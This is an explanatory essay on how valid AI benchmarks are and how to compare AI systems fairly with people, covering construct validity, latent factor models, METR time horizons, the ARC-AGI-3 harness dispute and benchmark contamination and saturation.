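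Writing the definition down before coding it lets people who can't check code object to it. For example, someone with a disability might notice that the list of patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

Many benchmark makers build a dataset directly from a loose definition. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers who had only a general definition of a stereotype. As Wallach and colleagues point out, workers could disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. A score based on their answers may therefore mix several definitions in unknown proportions.

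*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), an earlier paper on the same framework, offers a template in which researchers must state an amount, a concept, the instances to examine and the population they come from. "Measure this model's reasoning" includes only the concept. A version with all four would be "Measure the share of valid proofs among this model's answers to problems from first-year university exams."

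### Checking the test

Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". They recommend treating all these kinds of validity as types of evidence about whether the scores capture the concept. Four kinds come up most often in work on AI.

Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the important parts of the concept. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that pupils take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable, so a benchmark made from them provides little evidence of how a model handles large numbers.

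Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast something outside the test. A company might choose a model to fill in tax forms because it has a high reasoning score. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, uses this case and argues that the company would first need evidence that models with higher scores do the forms better. (Freiesleben's term for this is criterion validity, one of the 37.)

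Convergent validity means that tests of the same concept agree. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other. Discriminant validity means that tests of different concepts agree less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains why a test needs both. If MATH scores correlated as strongly with scores on geography trivia as with FrontierMath scores, they would be evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, not of mathematical skill specifically.

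Many existing benchmarks do badly on these last two checks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and compared how they ranked the models. Among the 17 capability benchmarks, those for different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as those for the same concept. Among the 39 safety benchmarks, those meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. In some cases, a shared design, such as multiple-choice scoring, predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

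BBQ tests models for bias with questions about social groups, and developers often report its accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a model. Desai and colleagues found that this score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. A developer could therefore report progress on bias when the model had mainly become better at reasoning.

These comparisons alone can't show which benchmarks are flawed, since two safety benchmarks may give different results only because their makers define safety differently. Desai and colleagues had no independently validated benchmark to use as a reference, so they compared each benchmark with its group as a whole. The close agreement among capability benchmarks is also ambiguous, because if developers improve reasoning and knowledge together, even perfect tests of the two would rank the models in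 much the same order.

### What benchmark makers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark developers make these checks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to discard papers that didn't present a suitable benchmark, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed those and kept 445.

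| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Use a contested definition (of those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compare results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Taken together, the first two rows show that about 59 per cent of benchmarks rest on a contested definition or none at all. This is the 21.8 per cent without a definition plus 47.8 per cent of the remaining 78.2 per cent. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) concludes from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That is too harsh on the contested ones, because a benchmark with a disputed but explicit definition of reasoning still measures something. A reader who prefers another definition can at least see how the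 two differ, which is impossible when the benchmark gives no definition.

The 53.4 per cent is also a generous count, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The low figure for statistics is easier to interpret. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A reader who does not know the margin could take a three-point lead due to chance as evidence of a better model.

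Two reviewers independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76 per cent of the time, so the percentages in the table are approximate. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that appear in product announcements.

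Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, state what the definition excludes, and score its components separately. When there is no agreed definition, it can help to state what doesn't count, for instance that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. The benchmark should then measure only that phenomenon. If a task also requires factual knowledge or a strict answer format, benchmark makers should test those separately.

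The review recommends that benchmark makers sample questions from a clearly described range of tasks instead of using whatever is at hand, explain what they changed if they reuse an older dataset, and keep some questions private in case models train on the public ones. It also recommends reporting uncertainty, studying whether errors come from the phenomenon being measured or from something else, and justifying each step from definition to claim. By these standards, the review judges GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but less clear as evidence of "logical reasoning".

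Benchmark makers could follow most of the checklist with modest effort. However, it includes comparing their results with those of related benchmarks, and they can't interpret that comparison without some idea of how closely the results should agree.

### What makes a test valid

Philosophers and psychologists have three main accounts of where that expectation comes from. Freiesleben compares them as foundations for testing language models.

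The causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, sets the strictest standard. Under it, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning is a real attribute and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet meet it for language models. Researchers have found the parts of a network behind some narrow abilities, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but no component that corresponds to reasoning in general. A strict follower of the causal account could conclude that people should stop talking about models' reasoning, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because such words help people describe and predict what models do.

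Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed the inferential account, in which validity depends on whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. A reasoning score could be good enough for choosing a homework tutor but not a legal adviser. The account avoids arguments about what exists inside a model. Freiesleben objects that it also offers little help in working out what reasoning is, and notes that Kane thought conclusions about theoretical attributes usually need a theory of how those attributes are related.

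The nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, starts from a theory they called a nomological network, a web of lawlike relations. A concept gets its meaning from its place in the web, much as a chess bishop is defined by how it moves. Reasoning, for example, is the ability used to complete sequences and solve logic puzzles, which rises with working memory and is roughly independent of emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit this pattern.

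Freiesleben prefers this account because it requires researchers to spell out what they mean without making any claim about a model's inner nature. To apply it, researchers draw the network, build a benchmark for each narrow task in it, combine the task scores into scores for broader capabilities, and check whether those scores correlate as the network predicts. If they don't, the researchers must revise either the benchmarks or the network.

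Borsboom has objected that few psychological terms have a network rich enough to pin down their meaning, and that even large correlations are not enough to show that a test is valid. Freiesleben answers that networks for language models can be much richer, because a researcher can give the same model hundreds of tests without tiring it. If reasoning did cause the scores, it would also produce the expected correlations, so finding them is necessary, even if not sufficient.

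The last step of the procedure is the hardest. Suppose a benchmark for emotional intelligence correlates strongly with one for reasoning. Either one of the benchmarks is faulty, or the two abilities go together in machines although they don't in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but two researchers could still see the same correlation and revise different things. Researchers who revise the network also change what they mean by reasoning, so their later results may no longer be about the same concept. They could limit this problem by publishing the network before they run the tests, along with the results that would make them give it up.

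This account suits a period when researchers are still working out what the concepts mean. Freiesleben accepts that the inferential account would have to supplement it once attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. Regulators arguably focus on those consequences already.

### One ability behind several scores

The latent factor model turns an expected pattern into numbers. "Latent" means hidden: nobody observes the ability, only the scores it is thought to influence. For a single ability, the model is

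score = loading × ability + error

The loading is how strongly a benchmark score depends on the ability. The error term is everything else that affects the score, such as confusing wording or an awkward answer format. It is simplest to put scores and ability on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. Then a model one standard deviation above average in ability should score 0.9 standard deviations above average on a benchmark with a loading of 0.9.

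Suppose that three mathematics benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and that their errors are unrelated to the ability and to each other. The ability is then the only thing any two benchmarks have in common, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

| Pair | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| First and third | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
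| Second and third | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |

In practice, researchers start with the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 and dividing by 0.56 gives 0.81, which is the square of the first loading, 0.9. This square is also the share of that benchmark's variation that comes from the ability. For the third benchmark the share is 0.49, so about half of the differences between models on it come from something else.

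Three correlations are just enough to calculate three loadings, so they can't be used to test whether the model is wrong. Adding a fourth benchmark makes a test possible. If it correlates at 0.54 with the first, its loading must be 0.6, and it should correlate at 0.42 with the third. An actual correlation of 0.80 would mean that the third and fourth benchmarks share something besides the common ability. It could be a second ability, such as geometry, or a multiple-choice format.

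With several abilities, each benchmark has a loading on each ability, and Kearns shows how to express the two checks in terms of these loadings. Two algebra benchmarks should both load on algebra (convergent validity), and a history benchmark should load on it less (discriminant validity). Researchers can specify in advance which loadings should be zero and test that theory, or they can estimate all the loadings from the data and interpret the resulting factors. The second approach gives them more freedom to choose what to call a factor after seeing the results.

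### Ability or model size

Real scores usually produce one very large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, with every loading above 0.76. If that factor were all the benchmarks shared, any two would correlate at about 0.58 or more. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used a related method and reports 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. The equivalent figure in human test batteries is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

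A mixed group of models would produce this factor even if their abilities were quite separate, so the factor does not by itself show general intelligence. If children aged five to fifteen take vocabulary and arithmetic tests, their scores will correlate strongly because older children do better on both. Shoe size will correlate with the scores too. Among children of the same age, the link between vocabulary and arithmetic would be weaker. Similarly, language models differ in size by factors of a hundred or more, and larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything.

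Kearns, a co-author of the 445-benchmark review, tested this explanation on 4,395 openly available models, using their scores on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and recognising a shape from drawing code. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, so size explains some of the overlap but leaves much of it unexplained.

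Kearns then fitted a standard factor model. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared, and model size predicted a little under half of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size as an influence on each ability. It also replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores start near the level of guessing and flatten out near 100 per cent. This version produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. The three factors correspond roughly to simple listing and parsing, judgments of meaning such as spotting sarcasm, and keeping track of many steps.

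Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion that stood in for size, but the thesis's own results don't quite support that. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it split the factor almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. In factor models of this kind, a researcher can also mix the factors in different proportions, adjust the loadings to match, and predict exactly the same scores, so the number of large factors depends partly on how the researcher chooses to present them.

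Prediction offers a less ambiguous comparison. Kearns hid one task at a time and predicted the highest scores on it from the models' results on the other tasks. The average error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for an existing method that summarises scores without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Size alone did far worse than either, so a model's scores on other tasks contain information that its size doesn't.

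A common factor therefore partly reflects model size, but probably not only that. Even the part that size predicts need not be spurious, since larger models may really be more able, just as older children know more words. But the overlap can't establish that the abilities are the same. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to think they aren't. Its analysis of hundreds of models found that different skills benefit from different ways of dividing computing power between model size and training data.

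*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* lists other things that models have in common besides size: most train on overlapping collections of internet text, developers all work to improve the same well-known benchmarks, and later models are better than earlier ones at everything. The paper finds that the main factor's share fell from 92 per cent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent once models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The later figure comes from four models, too few to tell whether the drop means that abilities are separating.

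### Tools made for people

All these methods were developed to study people and societies, and Kearns argues that whole systems from cognitive science can't simply be carried over to machines. The strength of this objection depends on what is carried over.

Questions from human tests transfer poorly to AI models, partly because the models may have trained on them. Freiesleben points out that validity depends partly on who takes the test, so decades of good results with people don't show that a test is valid for models. Wallach and colleagues warn against naively reusing tests designed for humans and call for re-examining validity whenever a test is used in a new setting.

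It is harder to judge whether theories of the human mind are a valid basis for AI tests. In a 2024 study that Kearns reviews, Ilić and Gignac sorted benchmark tasks into the abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which *A Definition of AGI* also uses. The scores of 591 models didn't fit that structure acceptably. They did fit a structure with one general factor and a second that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. This counts against assuming that machines have the human pattern of abilities, although the tasks came from a public leaderboard and may have been poor tests of those abilities.

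Freiesleben would still begin with the human theory, because people who hear that a model "reasons" will take the word to mean what it means for a person. That is a good reason to use the theory to define terms, but it doesn't justify inferring a model's working memory from its reasoning score.

The statistics are the part of human testing that transfers most easily to AI models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats tasks as test questions and models as the people answering them, and describes the analogy as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". Loadings are calculated the same way whatever produced the scores. It is harder to say what population the results apply to. As Kearns notes, companies may release only the models that did well in private tests, and the mix of models changes within months. Many models are also closely related. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed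 most of them as redundant, but Kearns kept nearly everything on the leaderboard, so the 4,395 models in that sample amount to far fewer independent cases.

Perrier (2025) adds in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary reliability checks assume the thing being measured stays the same between tests. Developers retrain and adjust AI systems, sometimes in ways an outside tester can't see, so evidence that a test was valid for one version may not hold for the next.

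Some researchers have responded by designing tests for machines from the start. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a personality questionnaire made for language models. Its designers compared the models' answers with a standard human questionnaire, then had people rate how the models behaved in 300 sample conversations. The models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour. The designers could discover this only by testing for predictive validity, a method psychologists developed for people.

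## Comparing a system with people under fair conditions

Even with a valid test, researchers need a human baseline before they can say that a system has reached human level. The baseline is the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Researchers have to decide whom to test, how many people to include, and how much time, help, practice and pay to give them. Each of these choices can move the baseline enough to change whether the system meets it.

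### Whom to test, and how

*VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for models that play visual games, compares systems with a different group of people on each of three benchmarks, so "human level" can mean something different each time. On ARC-AGI-3, the comparison is with members of the public who have never seen the game before. On AI GameStore, it is with the median score of 106 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. On BabyVision, it is with the average score of 16 adults who all have at least a bachelor's degree.

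These groups suit different claims. A system that programs better than the median adult hasn't achieved much, because the median adult can't program. A claim that it could replace software engineers requires comparing it with software engineers. Ordinary people are the right comparison for a claim about everyday reasoning, as in DeepMind's ten-faculty protocol.

The way researchers combine people's results matters as much as whom they choose. Suppose five people each solve 60 per cent of the questions on a test, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their average, which describes a typical member of the group, is 60 per cent. If a question counts as solved when at least one of them gets it right, the group scores about 99 per cent, as would a team that always recognises the right answer when one member finds it. A researcher could call either figure "human performance".

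Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format and tools. That is a good default, although identical conditions can still favour one side. For example, a one-hour limit constrains a person reading a long legal file but not a model. Pay can also affect results. The organisers of *ARC-AGI-3* paid participants $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few people rushed through many games and gave up on the hard ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the incentive, and the organisers excluded their sessions. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people can do when they try, but it makes human performance look better than it was across all participants.

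Readers often can't find out which choices the researchers made. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports in a toolkit for testing models that interpret images. Forty-nine had a human baseline, a higher share than the 32.4 per cent in Bean and colleagues' broader review. But only one of the 49 stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution, which can determine whether a person sees a small detail.

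*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, has a checklist for human baselines. Developers should state the number of participants, their qualifications and the recruitment method. They should also describe the resources participants could use, report the human results, and disclose any differences between the human and AI tests. If they compare different summary statistics, such as a human median with a model's average, they should explain why. Developers without a baseline should explain why one was inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of reference, such as expert judgment.

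These requirements aren't burdensome, since anyone who has run a human study already knows most of the required information. Even so, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard and found that they included many details inconsistently and omitted a few. A checklist also only lets readers notice that a study used a small or unsuitable group of people; it can't fix the problem.

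### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long people need to do it. It then finds out how hard a task a system can manage, rather than comparing the system's score with people's scores.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours, not two and a half. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The curve falls from near 100 per cent for very short tasks towards zero for very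 long ones. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the 80 per cent horizon is the shorter time at which it crosses 80 per cent.

Those two points determine the whole curve, so they give the expected success on a task of any other length. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that cites METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5, reports a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes for the model. Expected success at other lengths can be calculated using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 1 at the 50 per cent horizon and 4 at the 80 per cent horizon. METR's curve uses the logarithm of human time, so making a task longer by a given factor always divides the odds by the same amount.

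| Step for a one-hour task | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two horizons, in minutes | 137 ÷ 25 | 5.48 |
| Ratio of the 50% horizon to one hour | 137 ÷ 60 | 2.28 |
| Position between the horizons on a log scale | log 2.28 ÷ log 5.48 | 0.485 |
| Odds of success | 4 to the power 0.485 | 1.96 |
| Chance of success | 1.96 ÷ 2.96 | 66% |

GPT-5 should therefore succeed on about two thirds of METR's one-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

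A longer horizon can raise reliability less than expected. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, gives horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The attribution is doubtful, because Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the same 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Whichever model the figures describe, its 50 per cent horizon is five times GPT-5's, but the expected success rate on a one-hour task rises only from 66 to 81 per cent. Someone who needs a system to be right nearly every time would see a much smaller advance than the fivefold increase suggests.

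### How far to trust the horizon

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR warns that its professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. A programmer who already knows the project would often need less time than METR's figure, possibly much less. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, whereas much real work involves other people and unclear goals. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks.

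The estimates depend on which tasks are in the set and on how well METR knows how long people take to do them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The expansion raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed, and the new estimate still had a 95 per cent interval of 117 to 480 minutes. Of the 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. Opus 4.6 was at the limit of what this set could measure. Cotra, who works at METR, reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the model's 12-hour estimate, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks.

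An outside check of the method, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the rate of growth changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that the horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's professionals were systematically slower or faster than others by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's expected success rate on a one-hour task could then be anywhere from 50 to 79 per cent. METR also ignores failed attempts when it averages human times, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. This error makes AI systems look worse, while the professionals' lack of background knowledge makes the systems look better, and nobody knows whether the two effects cancel out.

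Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal steps in ability. Over most of the range, tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, but tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them half an hour. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

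METR updated its task set in November 2026, adding tasks that take people much longer than the earlier ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish some tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate. This is very fast progress on work that a computer can check.

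The results were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal also reports METR's cautions that most human times in the new set are estimates and that the set contains few judgment tasks.

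The author and investor Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At 80 per cent success, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and forecasts based on METR's results were 33 and 41 times longer. These ratios suggest that a horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor guide to the ordinary work of a research company, which is roughly what METR says too. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because they compare real work with an extrapolation.

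### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 compares people and systems directly, and it led to the clearest recent dispute about what a fair comparison is. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the goal or the rules. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require players to combine what they have learned. The test is run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The foundation wants players to learn each game from scratch, so the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

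The score for a level is the human number of actions divided by the system's number, squared. If the human figure is 10, a system that takes 20 actions gets 25 per cent and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions, when it could earn at most 4 per cent for the level.

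To get the human figures, the organisers tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, ten for each game. They asked people to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off after 30. A game qualified if at least two of the ten completed every level at their first attempt. For many games, six or more did. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games is therefore true of people collectively, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

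The human baseline for each ARC-AGI-3 level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This is a good standard for efficient play but a demanding one for "human level". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but one would expect an average well below 100 per cent because the baseline excludes players who got stuck and the formula squares any shortfall.

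### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best models scored below 1 per cent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games, which the foundation withholds from the public. OpenAI thought this score was oddly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, so it examined the harness, the foundation's software for running the test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and some short notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

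OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning from one turn to the next and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and compacting long histories. The foundation ran Astra in both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

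| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. For these games, being able to build on earlier work mattered more than thinking hard before each move. The games may still require reasoning, because the setting controls only the model's hidden thinking, and a model may also work things out in its visible replies.

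In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had chosen this measure of efficiency in advance and had expected people to stay ahead on it for longer.

People cost less than the system. The semi-private set has 55 games, so the 99.9 per cent run cost about $342 per game. Participants received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, and most of that was compensation for their time. The foundation also calculated a human cost based only on the price of electricity equal to the energy a brain uses, which came to less than a tenth of a cent per game. Which comparison is fair depends on whether the question is what a job costs or how efficiently a mind works.

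### The model or the whole system

Both harnesses can be defended as fair. The argument for the standard one is that every company's model gets the same simple interface, so differences in score come from the models. The foundation also worries that a clever harness might contain its builders' intelligence. Before the launch, it had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0 with or without the harness. A high score with such a harness can show that a person found a good strategy for one kind of game and gave it to the model.

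OpenAI replies that a generic harness isn't neutral. It says its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests them in a condition few customers would choose. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, because outsiders often can't separate a model from the parts around it and the result should reflect how people will use it. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that the same model counts as more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

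The foundation's worry about hand-built strategies applies less to the Provider Adapter, which stores and summarises what the model has already worked out and wasn't designed for these games. The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, since the human players remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. That argument doesn't extend to a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own programs. For one maze game, Astra built a route finder and a combat planner. The human players had no computer to program, so the foundation treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

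A buyer comparing products should therefore want the score for the whole system, while a researcher comparing what different companies' models can do unaided has good reason to want the standard score. The foundation has decided to publish both, with labels, but people who want a single number for "the model" will still disagree about which one to quote.

Labelling scores with their test conditions matters because people repeat the scores without them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 per cent, and many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, so the gap cannot be credited to the model alone, and that the outlet's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

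The valid comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent, both scored in the standard harness on the same set of games. By that comparison, 55 of the 92 points come from the change of model and the other 37 from giving Astra a better harness. The headline on Constantin's article is therefore too strong, since a large part of the score came from the model. OpenAI's experiment with Sol, the older model, supports this, because similar memory settings raised its score to only 38.3 per cent, even on the easier public games.

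Even a score of 99.9 per cent on the games doesn't measure what the system can do elsewhere. The foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the real world often has neither.

### Leaked questions, faulty grading and full marks

A comparison under equal conditions can still mislead if the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, consists of real problems from open-source software projects. A system writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

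Memorized fixes raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors don't cancel out when a model is compared with a person. Suppose a model and an engineer can each solve 70 of 100 problems on their own. Faulty tests reject ten correct fixes from each, which leaves both with 60. The model has also memorized the published fixes for ten problems it couldn't otherwise have solved, so it scores 70 and appears better than an equally able engineer. A memorized fix can even pass a faulty test that rejects other correct answers, because the test was written to accept the published fix.

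Keeping questions private reduces the first problem but can't remove it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving puzzles from an earlier version of the test, used the test's numbering of colours even though the instructions hadn't included it. The organisers inferred that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material. Practice on thousands of similar puzzles would help a model even if it had never seen the private ones.

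The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5 per cent when the tier opened in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Epoch has since declared the tier saturated. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) gives Astra's score as 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI rounds to 98. The progress is real, but the test can measure little more of it. A model ten times as capable as Astra could score at most 2.4 points higher, and near the top a single flawed question can decide which of two models ranks first.

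Replacing benchmarks with harder ones makes the human baseline more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours. This would require at least 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Researchers may increasingly rely on estimates of human performance, as METR already does for most of its long tasks, just when systems approach or surpass the people they are compared with.

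### Before accepting that a system matches people

Suppose a company announces that its system matches lawyers at checking contracts. A reader needs to know which lawyers took part and how many. Trainees and senior partners would set different standards, and a small group gives only a rough estimate of how well lawyers like them perform. If ten lawyers averaged 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for similar lawyers could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 87 per cent, so a score of 84 per cent wouldn't establish that the system is better than they are. The reader also needs to know whether the company compared the system with the lawyers' average, their best result or their combined answers.

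The customer should also compare the conditions. If the system could search a legal database and the lawyers couldn't, the result is weak evidence of who reads contracts better. The lawyers' time limit and pay also matter, as does the number of attempts the system had, because the best of ten answers isn't comparable with a lawyer's only one. If the announcement also claims an improvement on last year's version, both versions need to have run in the same harness. The customer should confirm that this harness is part of the product on sale.

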